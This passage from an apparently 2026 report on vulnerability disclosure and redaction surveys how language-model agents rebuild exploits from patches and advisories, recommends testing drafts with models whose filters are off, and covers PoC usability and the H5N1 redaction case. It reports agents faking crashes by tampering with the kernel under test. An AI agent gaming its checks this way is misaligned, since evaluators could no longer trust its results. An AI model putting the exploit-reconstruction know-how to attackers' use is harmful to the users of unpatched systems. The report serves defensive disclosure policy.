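More recent figures vary with the flaws and archives researchers choose. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found exploits on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for 2.5% of CVEs. The median lag between a CVE's publication and the exploit's appearance was six days in 2023 and 2024 and one day in 2025. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) covered only serious flaws with a public proof of concept and known use by attackers, and found a median of 12 days from disclosure.

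Some of the recent speed-up in exploits is probably not real. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, but it attributes much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which is misleading or does not work. A useless exploit posted on the first day lowers the median time to exploit as much as a working one does.

### How soon attacks come in 2025 and 2026

Most of the comparisons above use data from 2023 or earlier. Current statistics show a shorter time from disclosure to attack, but how much shorter depends on where the measurement starts and ends.

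Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw has fallen to minus seven days, so attacks on average begin a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports averages of 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. A few extreme cases can greatly change such a mean. According to the security company ProjectDiscovery, Google's figure of five days for 2023 leaves out 15 outliers, and including them raises it to 47 days. Flaws that attackers were using long before anyone disclosed them likewise pull the negative averages down considerably.

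VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and it added 495 in the first half of 2026. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) reports medians, which are steadier than averages. The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

The share of flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication moved the other way. According to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), it rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The day of publication is an imperfect marker because, as Garrity told *Infosecurity Magazine*, some flaws appear in public advisories before they get a CVE entry (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

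Statistics that group flaws by year of publication can exaggerate how much faster exploitation has become. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) presents a "Zero Day Clock" on which the mean time to exploit falls from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in 2026. Because the data end on 1 July 2026, a first exploit could appear about eight years after publication for a 2018 flaw but six months at most for a 2026 flaw, so some of the fall was inevitable. The clock also measures the time until exploit code becomes public, rather than the time until the first attack. When the same chart uses the date on which a European database listed the flaw as exploited, the 2026 mean is five days.

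Observing every flaw for the same length of time avoids the first of these problems. Garrity found that attackers had used roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, in line with counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Rapid early exploitation has not grown with the number of published flaws, which rose 45% in six months. Other catalogues show a different trend. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that confirmed attacks on newly disclosed serious flaws rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025.

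Recorded exploitation dates are unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre traced the exploitation dates of 3,756 flaws back to their sources. About two-thirds were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the first attack. Only 875 came from first-hand sightings, most of them by decoy machines.

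In their first attempt, 40% of the dates were wrong because one automated collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. Correcting that mistake cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Anyone testing whether published code leads to attacks would have found a very strong link in the uncorrected data, because many of the recorded attacks were only the publication of code.

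| Source | What the clock measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Patch to first attack | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Garrity | CVE publication to first evidence of attack | Median of 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Mosk | CVE publication to first public evidence of attack | Median of 17 days for most vendors' flaws, January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure to earliest record of attack, leaving out flaws attacked before disclosure | Median of 298 days, all years |
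| *Certifying Ghosts* | Publication to first public exploit code | Mean of about 3 hours for 2026 |

None of these figures can be used directly as a value for *A*, because they cover only the small minority of flaws that somebody eventually exploited or wrote code for. Mosk's breakdown is more useful because it separates the attacks that withholding might affect from those it can't. Outside the Glasswing firms, the Chinese firms and the 26 large firms used for comparison, attackers exploited 1,265 of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. For 41% of these, attacks had begun by publication. The first evidence of attacks came within 90 days after publication for another 25%, and later for the remaining third.

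Keeping exploit code private for a month or two can delay first attacks only in the middle group. The effect of longer secrecy on the last group is harder to judge. Those attackers may have been waiting for someone to publish a tool, in which case it would have delayed them, or they may have had better targets.

Even in the first group, withholding may limit how far the attacks spread. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret for an average of 312 days. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. A few capable groups had evidently kept the flaws to themselves, and others joined in after disclosure. The attack counts don't show how many of the newcomers needed published code and how many needed only to know that the flaw existed.

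## How quickly the missing part can be rebuilt

Attackers who lack exploit code can sometimes reconstruct it. Reconstruction means recovering the withheld part of a finding from the published part, a patch or earlier literature. In a partial release, the time this takes largely determines *A*, the day attackers are ready. Language models have made reconstruction much faster since 2024.

A patch is often the best clue to an undisclosed flaw. Anyone with both the old and new versions of the program can compare them, and the flaw usually lies near a difference. If the new version rejects some kind of input that the old one accepted, that input probably triggered the flaw. A written description reveals less, but a sentence naming the faulty feature can still cut the search from hundreds of thousands of lines of code to a few hundred. The finder can leave details out of the description, but the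 patch has to be released because users need it.

### Working back from a patch

In 2008, *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, showed that a computer could do part of this work. Their software compared five Microsoft programs with the patched versions and, for each one, produced an input that triggered the flaw. This usually took a few minutes, and in the fastest case less than 30 seconds. Windows computers took about a day to check for a new patch, so whoever received it first had hours to attack computers that didn't have it yet. Brumley and colleagues concluded that anyone with the patch should be assumed to have an exploit.

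The security company Errata Security thought this was overstated. In a 2008 blog post, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*, it said that hackers had been working back from patches by hand for some time, and that the new software automated only one of the many steps to a working exploit, and only in certain cases. Brumley and colleagues defined an exploit broadly, as any input that made the program break a safety rule, so some of their exploits might only have crashed it. They also covered only flaws that a vendor fixes by adding a missing check, and did not claim that the method would always work.

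### What language models changed

Language models can use the description, not just the patch. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 attack 15 known flaws in a sealed test environment. They set it up as an agent, meaning a model that can run commands and act on the results. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) when given their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. It correctly identified five flaws without the descriptions, so the descriptions must have helped with more than finding the flaws. Nine other models exploited none even with the descriptions.

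The 87% needs some caution. With 15 flaws, one more success or failure moves the rate by almost seven points. Fang and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, and single attempts succeeded only 40% of the time. Most of the flaws were in web software. They left out flaws they could not reproduce themselves, including some whose descriptions were too thin, which favours informative descriptions. The agent could also search the web, where somebody might already have posted instructions. (Fang and colleagues made a partial release of their own: they kept the agent's prompt out of the public paper and offered it on request.)

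*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger sample of 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. Each model received a program's source code and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long, and had to produce an input that would crash the unpatched version but not the patched one. The best models reproduced about a fifth of the flaws. GPT-4.1, which came third of eleven models in the main comparison, reproduced 3.5% from the code alone and about 9% with the description.

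That was in mid-2025. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached 83.1%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. These descriptions are fairly detailed, because they come from programmers' notes on their own fixes and Wang and colleagues discarded any flaw whose note said too little about its location and cause. A deliberately vague announcement would give a model less information.

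Real CVE entries are more uneven. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that reads an entry and the pages it links to, sets up the vulnerable program, and writes an exploit and a test that the exploit works. It reproduced 428 of 841 recent flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. In the 25 most common categories, it reproduced 56% of the flaws that had a public proof-of-concept exploit and 43% of those that did not. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the lack of public code was not much of an obstacle.

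Ullah and colleagues also took 15 flaws that the system could reliably reproduce from a complete record and gave it up to three tries with parts of the record removed. It reproduced 11 without the security advisory and any PoC in it, 10 without the patch, and 9 from the description alone. One flaw took nine minutes and $0.67 to reproduce without the advisory, and 20 minutes and $4.50 without either the advisory or the patch.

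The programmer's note explaining a patch can also help an attacker. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI model on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that people had already shown to be exploitable. Given the patch and its note, the model crashed the unpatched kernel in 56 cases, at an average of $4 and 19 minutes per flaw, failures included. Without the note, the number fell to 39. Removing the note made no difference when it hadn't disclosed a flaw. An open-source project cannot hide the changed code, but its developers can choose what to write in the note.

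### From a crash to a working exploit

Most of these tests asked only for proof that the flaw existed, often a crash. In the hotel lock example, this is closer to jamming the lock than to opening the door. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested the remaining step by giving models an input that already triggered the flaw and asking for an exploit that took control. With standard defences switched off and a limit of two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120.

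In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. The model produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla had posted the code for the patch behind the first exploit 18 days before releasing it to users.

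Xiao and colleagues then tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. The model had only Microsoft's short public advisories and compiled code, which is much harder to read than source code. It again built eight exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each one gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

By November 2026 the best agents could often reproduce a flaw without a description of it. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents only the compiled program before and after a patch. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, reproduced 88 of 100 flaws and exploited 20, at an average of $28 and just over two hours per flaw. Including failed attempts, each working exploit cost about $140. A working exploit for the hardened Windows kernel cost Xiao and colleagues 14 times as much.

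| Study | What the model received | Flaws reproduced | Working exploits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | CVE description | Not counted separately | 13 of 15 | $3.52 per attempt |
| Ullah and colleagues | CVE entry, linked pages and source code | 428 of 841 | Not counted separately | $2.77 per flaw |
| Pu and colleagues | Source code and patch | 56 of 100 | Not tested | $4.02 per flaw |
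| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Patch in readable form | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 | Not given |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Compiled patch and advisory | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | Compiled patch only | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 | $28 per flaw |

Wijayadi and colleagues also measured how much the patch helps an attacker. On 20 of the flaws, the GPT-5.6 agent reproduced 55% when it had only the old program and 90% when it also had the patched version. The share it exploited rose from 10% to 25%. On 50 flaws for which it had the patch, adding a written description did not help. It exploited 24% without the description and 20% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

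### What a description is now worth

The same description therefore delays reproduction of the flaw less each year. If a finder had published one of the CyberGym descriptions in mid-2025 and kept the rest private, the best model available would have failed to reproduce the flaw about four times in five. By April 2026, with nothing more published, the best model then would have failed about one time in six.

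Cheaper reconstruction also makes an attack worthwhile for more people. The attacker in the earlier attack-kit example would not spend $20,000 on an exploit worth $15,000. But a Windows exploit cost Xiao and colleagues $2,000, and at that price the attacker has no reason to wait for somebody to publish code. The $2,000 covers only the use of the model, Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale when they ran the test. However, they also tested models that were on general sale, with the safeguards turned off, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, built two of the Firefox exploits.

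Once a patch is out, a vague description probably no longer holds back a capable attacker for long, at least in software with few other defences. It may still stop people who lack the money, the AI model or the patience to rebuild the missing part. Before the patch, the description is the main clue, so leaving out details does more to slow attackers.

Experience is a poor guide to how hard the missing part will be to rebuild. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one in the "unlikely" group. Xiao and colleagues point out that the ratings reflect what human researchers find difficult. A finder who decides what to withhold based on what would have stopped a colleague a few years ago is making the same mistake.

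### Where reconstruction still fails

In the Linux tests, the model reproduced 64% of ordinary flaws but only 29% of those that appear when two operations collide at the wrong moment. The model also depended on accurate clues. In one case, neither the note nor the changed code mentioned the part of the kernel that the flaw damaged, and the model pursued the wrong part in every version of the experiment.

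Standard defences stop most exploits, even after a model has found the flaw. When Wang and colleagues switched on these defences in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. In CyberBinGym, only two of the best agent's 20 exploits still worked, although chance and technical failures caused part of that drop.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested whether AI models could exploit patched flaws in the engine that runs website code in Google's Chrome, with every defence on. Commercially available models nearly always reached the faulty code but seldom got much further. An unreleased model used 18 of the 41 flaws to take control. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that this newer model made large gains on attacks against current, off-the-shelf products but solved none of the challenges in the hardest group.

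Test conditions also differ from a real attack, mostly in ways that make the model's task easier. Xiao and colleagues attacked Firefox's engine outside the full browser. They note that a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Nobody was defending the test machines, and the developers had turned off the filters that normally block such requests. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in ExploitGym.

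Other conditions make the models look weaker than they are. Wang and colleagues allowed one two-hour attempt, and Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits when they extended the limit to six hours. Some of the 898 flaws they tested may be impossible to exploit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that scores on many of the tests used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to the maximum, which hid a real difference in skill at writing exploits.

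Defenders can use the same tools. A hospital's IT department that has no PoC may be able to have a model rebuild one and then use it to check whether its own systems are vulnerable and whether the patch works. In the exposure-window calculation, faster reconstruction shortens both *d*, the delay that withholding causes defenders, and *a*, the delay it causes attackers. If both approach zero, it matters little whether the finder publishes the detail.

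After understanding a flaw, defenders still have to write a patch, test it and install it, and those steps have not sped up as much. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) begins to test whether agents can find a flaw, reproduce it and repair it. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Finding flaws has clearly outpaced repairing them, although many of the reports may have been recent and some projects may have fixed flaws without telling the company.

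### Testing a redacted draft

A finder can't rely on general statistics or expert intuition to judge how much a particular draft gives away, so the finder should test it. They can give the redacted draft to a capable reader who has current tools and did not work on the finding, and see whether that reader can rebuild the missing part. Ullah and colleagues' experiment is a good model because they compared several versions of the same record.

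Three versions are enough. One tester gets only what is already public, including the patch if there is one. Another gets that and the redacted draft, and a third gets the full draft. They need to be different people, or fresh sessions of the same model, since nobody can forget what they have read. Suppose the results are these, with invented figures:

| What the tester receives | Successes in 20 attempts | Median time to success |
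|---|---|---|
| Public material only | 1 | 9 hours |
| Public material and redacted draft | 12 | 3 hours |
| Public material and full draft | 19 | 1 hour |

This redaction has failed. The draft raises the success rate from 5% to 60%, and the cuts delay a successful attacker by about two hours, while users may need two weeks to install a patch. The finder could cut another detail and test again. If the first tester had succeeded 12 times, however, further cuts would be pointless, because attackers could already rebuild the attack from public material. If the third tester had failed throughout, the finder could not judge the redaction from the test, because the testers were not good enough.

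The finder should use the strongest model they can get, with its filters off, because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for a successful redaction. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that lift some filters for approved security researchers. The finder should run the test on an isolated machine and give the model saved copies of the public material instead of live web search. If the model runs on a company's servers, the finder is also disclosing the draft to that company and needs the company to agree to keep the draft confidential.

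Somebody must check each apparent success. In four cases, Pu and colleagues caught their agents faking crashes by tampering with the kernel they were supposed to attack. An agent may also succeed through a different flaw, as happened in 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 break-ins in ExploitGym. Such a success is not evidence that the redaction failed, but it gives the finder another flaw to report.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't rebuild the missing part. In CyberBinGym, the best agent exploited 12% of 20 flaws with one try and 25% with three. If a model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is 26% after ten failures and 6% after 50. Even at a 6% success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a nearly 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

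The test works best in software, where a crash on an isolated machine harms nobody. In biology, carrying out the attack would itself be dangerous, so the test can go no further than an expert judging what the draft reveals. In any field, the result holds only for the tools used. A finder who tests a draft in January and publishes in June should first retest it with any models released in between, because nobody can take back a description once it is public.

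## What defenders lose when details are missing

A missing detail delays some defenders more than others, depending on what they would use it for. A hospital can decide whether to install a patch tonight without seeing the attack code, but an engineer who has to check that the patch works may need that code to start.

### What defenders do with details

| Task | Detail it needs | What could replace attack code |
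|---|---|---|
| Choose which flaw to fix first | Product, severity and whether attacks have begun (second level) | Nothing; the task doesn't need code |
| Check whether their own systems are exposed | Affected versions, including copies inside other products (second level) | A harmless test |
| Write detection rules | What an attack looks like (fourth level) | A ready-made rule, for everyone except the people who write it |
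| Confirm that a patch works | An input that triggers the flaw (fourth level) | A test from the vendor or finder |
| Catch an incomplete fix | The cause of the flaw and the method of attack (fourth level) | No full substitute |

In December 2025, defenders had to begin these tasks without attack code. Lachlan Davidson had found a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and it was given the maximum severity score of 10. React's developers and the company Vercel announced the flaw and released a patch on 3 December. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) explains that Davidson held back the details to give people time to patch. A working proof of concept from someone else began to circulate about 30 hours later.

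Defenders need little more than the basic facts to choose what to fix first. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores, affected versions and advice on fixes to CVE entries, although Robin The (2026), in *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, sees a critical gap between these records and evidence of real attacks. Knowing that exploit code exists helps defenders set priorities, but hardly any of them need to read it to do so. Kenna Security's data also suggest that publishing the code early doesn't make defenders fix vulnerabilities faster.

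Defenders start checking for exposure with a list of affected versions, but with React2Shell that list could mislead them. Next.js, a popular framework, contains its own copy of React that many inventory tools did not detect, so Next.js got a second CVE entry. Version checks also raised false alarms, because some hosting companies had added protections that made unpatched sites safe. Davidson could not offer a public test to show whether a site was vulnerable and advised people in doubt to patch, which is good advice when the only consequence of a mistake is one unnecessary update.

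Some tests do more than check a version number but stop short of an attack. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) describes one that triggers the vulnerable behaviour without running any of the tester's code on the server. Defenders can use a test like this instead of attack code to check their own systems, but it also shows attackers roughly where to look.

Detection rules need more detail, but a few people can write them for many users to install. Meta, which received Davidson's report, and Vercel worked with firewall and hosting companies, so some customers were protected as soon as the CVE entry appeared. By its own timeline, the security company CrowdSec (2025) added a blocking rule about 11 hours before the first working PoC became public, and its network detected the first attacks three hours after the PoC. A first rule evidently did not require public code. Such code may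 help with later rules, because some of the exploits Baines reviewed included ways to bypass firewalls, which rule writers could then study.

To confirm that a patch works, somebody has to run the triggering input against both the old version and the new one. The vendor can do this with a proof of concept that the finder sends privately. Customers usually trust the vendor, though a harmless test would let them check for themselves.

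If a patch blocks only the exact attack in the finder's report, a test that replays that attack will pass while a slightly different attack still works. Finding the gap takes someone who understands the cause and tries variations. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, said in 2022 that 10 to 20 percent of its purchases resulted from incomplete or inadequate patches, according to Duo. The share of all patches that are faulty may be quite different. In *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, Gorenc (2022) announced that the initiative would give vendors 30 to 90 days to repair such flaws instead of the usual 120.

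Trend Micro (2022), which sells security products, warned that a faulty or incomplete patch could cost an organisation more than $400,000. That estimate may be too high, but withholding the attack method after a patch does the most damage when the patch is flawed, because fewer outsiders can check the vendor's work.

### How usable public attack code is

Defenders already work without public attack code for most flaws. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 databases and tried to match them to the 234,982 CVEs issued by July 2024. They found no report for 78.9% of the CVEs.

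Deliberate withholding explains only part of that gap. Fewer than a fifth of the reports gave a CVE number, so some of the missing PoCs probably exist but are hard to match to a flaw. More than 11,000 references in the US database lead to one closed website. Even so, 21.1% is far above the 4.1% of CVEs for which Householder and colleagues found a public exploit within a year. Dang and colleagues set no time limit and included developers' bug trackers, which probably explains much of the difference.

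On average, the reports that do exist contain 70.3% of the components Dang and colleagues looked for. About 82% of the reports name the software version and 58% give the steps that trigger the flaw, but only 0.8% explain how to tell that the test has succeeded. Without that explanation, a defender who runs a PoC and sees nothing happen can't tell whether the system is safe or the test is broken. Attackers need the explanation less because they have other ways to notice a successful break-in, so it is a good detail to include in any published PoC.

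Dang and colleagues also had security researchers try to reproduce 150 flaws that had PoC reports. Using only the reports, they succeeded with 42 (28.0%). They then combined reports from different databases and used language models to fill gaps, diagnose errors and adapt old code, which raised the total to 118 (78.7%). Most of the remaining attempts failed because they could no longer obtain or set up the old software.

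The results also suggest what defenders lose when they get written steps instead of code:

| What triggers the flaw | Reproduced from the reports alone | Reproduced after extra work as well | Average time, excluding setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 34 of 83 | 79 of 83 | 3 hours |
| Steps carried out by hand | 8 of 67 | 39 of 67 | 5.5 hours |

Differences in the kinds of flaw may explain some of this gap. Losing a few hours per flaw is minor compared with the weeks that many organisations take to install a patch. The delay is more serious for a company that writes detection rules for thousands of customers, because they all have to wait for it to finish.

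### Fake and malicious code

A defender who can't get proof-of-concept code from the person who found a flaw may take it from a stranger. Exploit-DB, an established archive, checks the exploits it publishes, but GitHub does not. In *Beyond the Surface* (2022), El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya of Leiden University examined 47,285 GitHub repositories offering proof-of-concept exploits and judged 899 (1.9%) malicious, meaning that they did something harmful beyond the advertised exploit, such as installing malware on the computer of the person running it. Stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", didn't help identify the malicious repositories, because at least three-quarters of both the malicious and the other repositories had none.

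The same team later removed duplicate repositories and checked a sample of the automated warnings by hand. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya report in *SecurePoC* (2025) that about 2.5% of 20,423 unique repositories were probably malicious. They call this a lower bound because they left out some warning signs, including suspicious network addresses. But the manual check rejected 238 of 281 warnings from a service that combines many virus scanners. The earlier study relied heavily on the same service, so its 1.9% may include some false alarms, although that study did screen out known hacking tools.

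The Leiden studies don't show whether withholding trustworthy code drives defenders towards fakes, an argument that people who favour publication could make. Neither study compared flaws that had trustworthy code with flaws that had none. In one of their cases, which points against the argument, a criminal group posted 49 malicious PoCs, at least one of them for a 2020 flaw that had the third-highest number of PoCs in the Leiden collection. The good supply of real code did not deter the group, which hid its malware in a copy of a genuine exploit.

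React2Shell supports the argument better, at least for fakes that are useless rather than malicious. According to Baines, whose team at VulnCheck reviews public exploits, the first wave was almost entirely useless AI-generated code. That changed when a working PoC appeared on 4 December and other developers began to build on it. By noon on 10 December, the team had accepted 128 exploits and rejected 127. The totals don't separate exploits rejected before the working PoC appeared from those rejected after, so they can't be used to determine how much of the problem the shortage caused.

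Davidson warned that someone might run a fake PoC against a vulnerable site, see it fail and wrongly conclude that the site was safe. Some publications and vulnerability databases had already linked to the fakes. Davidson explained how to recognise a fake, without releasing the real exploit, and other finders who withhold code could do the same.

### Why developers publish, and what changes their minds

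Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 developers, who gave both public-spirited and personal reasons for their work. Several wanted to prove that a risk was real so that somebody would fix it, or to help others reproduce the problem. They also mentioned professional recognition and the satisfaction of showing that they understood a flaw. One said the most enjoyable part was writing a fully weaponised PoC. Al Alsadi and colleagues point out that developers' pride in their work makes the code both more thorough and more dangerous.

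A vendor's response can change how much people release about the flaws they find. One developer reported a flaw to Microsoft, felt ignored and posted his script online. He says a patch arrived three days later, though Microsoft may already have been working on one. Another tried to report flaws in some smart lights and was told to go away. He still avoids mentioning a deadline in his first message, because he thinks a threat is more likely to get lawyers involved than to get the flaw fixed.

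Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that vendor responsiveness is the main influence on disclosure decisions. Their sixteen interviews can show that responsiveness affects these decisions, but are too few to show how often. The participants were all men, recruited largely through professional networks. They may have presented themselves favourably, although the researchers checked many of their claims against public records, and one participant admitted that he used to sell proof-of-concept exploits.

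The exploit developers guard against misuse mainly by delaying release. One publishes only after users have had several months to install the patch, and another keeps weaponised code private for a year or two. Others store their code under strict security or write it so that it won't crash the system under test. One developer distanced himself from the work after a full exploit he had helped build reached the wrong hands and several organisations were attacked.

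### When the basic facts are missing

Defenders against React2Shell had the basic facts but at first no working code. In 2025, customers of the security company Fortinet at first lacked even the basic facts about a flaw. According to CyberScoop's *Fortinet’s delayed alert on actively exploited defect put defenders at a disadvantage*, Fortinet released an update on 28 October for FortiWeb, a firewall that protects websites. The update fixed a flaw that let attackers take over the device completely, but the release notes did not mention any specific vulnerability. Fortinet published a CVE entry and a warning 17 days later.

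Attackers had been using the flaw since early October, and the security company Defused had published an exploit it caught in use. Customers needed to know that this update was urgent, because updates can break other systems and many organisations put off routine ones. More attack code would not have helped them much. Ben Harris, chief executive of the security company watchTowr, thought that anyone who had not updated before the announcement had probably been hacked already. An earlier announcement could have protected customers whom attackers had not yet reached, though it could not have prevented the attacks before 28 October.

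Fortinet said that it acted as soon as it learned of the flaw and that it balances customers' security with "responsible transparency". It did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked specifically about silent patching, which means releasing a fix without announcing it. Rapid7 (2025) thought the update might have broken the exploit only by coincidence, in which case Fortinet would not have chosen to keep quiet about a fix.

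A vendor that patches silently to avoid alerting attackers hides the flaw more effectively from customers than from capable attackers. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, quoted in Decipher (2025), says that attackers take new releases apart whether or not the vendor announces a flaw. The experiments on reconstruction from compiled patches support Condon's claim, and one of the developers Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed described finding flaws this way himself.

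An update also can't remove an intruder who is already inside. VulnCheck told FortiWeb customers to look for unauthorised accounts and to ask Fortinet for indicators of compromise, which are traces that reveal an attack, such as addresses or file signatures.

A shortage of indicators can lead researchers to release attack details. In June 2025, Citrix disclosed CitrixBleed 2, a flaw in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use for remote access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share CitrixBleed 2 Detection Analysis After Initial Hold* reports that watchTowr at first withheld the technical details because so many devices were still unpatched. It later published its analysis because so few indicators were available that customers were struggling to assess their situation.

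Citrix's own statements did not help defenders. TechRadar's *CitrixBleed 2 exploits are now in the wild, so patch now* reported that a Citrix blog post said there was no evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw, while the post's question-and-answer section cited "evidence of active exploitation", though this may have referred to a different flaw.

A finder who wants the attack code to stay private therefore has a practical reason to publish affected versions and signs of compromise promptly. Some of these signs reveal part of the method, such as a copy of the request that an attacker sent to the device. A list of the attackers' network addresses, or of the account names they created, reveals very little.

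## Deciding what to cut from a biology paper

Biologists rarely remove anything from a paper for security reasons. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) knew of no example in the life sciences before 2013. Two cases from around that time are well documented. In one, a US government board asked two teams to remove details from their bird flu papers, then changed its mind. In the other, a Californian team published its discovery of a botulinum toxin without the toxin's genetic sequence. In both cases, health laboratories wanted the details that worried people.

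### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two laboratories altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some ways. Ron Fouchier led one laboratory, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. Until then, nobody had been sure that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals.

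Fouchier and Kawaoka submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous, non-binding advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments.

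The board's members gave their reasons in *Science* on 31 January 2012. They thought the general result was valuable because governments could prepare for such a virus to arise naturally. But the details might help a person, organisation or government make one deliberately, and the members judged the possible harm to be unusually large. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

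Defenders wanted the details too. A laboratory that tests viruses from sick poultry can watch for dangerous genetic changes only if it knows which ones they are. Swire calls this hard case information sharing. The US government acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a way to give the missing parts to people with a legitimate need.

While that work went on, the journals put off publication, and on 20 January the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment.

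### Why nobody could share the missing details

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and concluded that redacting them was not workable. They preferred full publication, but only after a delay to allow time to explain the research to the public and review the safety of further work on the altered viruses.

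Part of their reasoning was that the methods were not new, and some of the experts thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing fairly easily. The rest was the difficulty of getting the full text to defenders. Someone would have to decide who qualified for it, run the system, send the details securely to laboratories all over the world, and keep them confidential afterwards. The group agreed that nobody could set this up quickly, but thought such a system might be useful in future.

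Casadevall and colleagues report that the board later learned that export controls, among other factors, meant research had to be published in full or not at all. US export rules largely exempt research that anyone can read, but a file sent privately to selected foreign laboratories may need a licence. A redacted paper with a private annex could therefore be harder to distribute legally than the full paper.

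Some participants in the Geneva meeting had a stake in its outcome, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, editors from both journals, and officials from the US institute that had funded the research. Paul Keim, the NSABB's chair, and Anthony Fauci, the head of the funding institute, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, told CIDRAP that the WHO also had to protect a fragile agreement on sharing virus samples. Countries that supply samples might well stop if others keep the results from them.

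### How the board reversed itself

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

The majority now thought that the papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence about the virus in the wild suggested that knowing the genetic changes could improve surveillance. Members also worried that other countries would think the United States was keeping useful health information to itself. But they still advised Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would let somebody make a virus with both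 properties.

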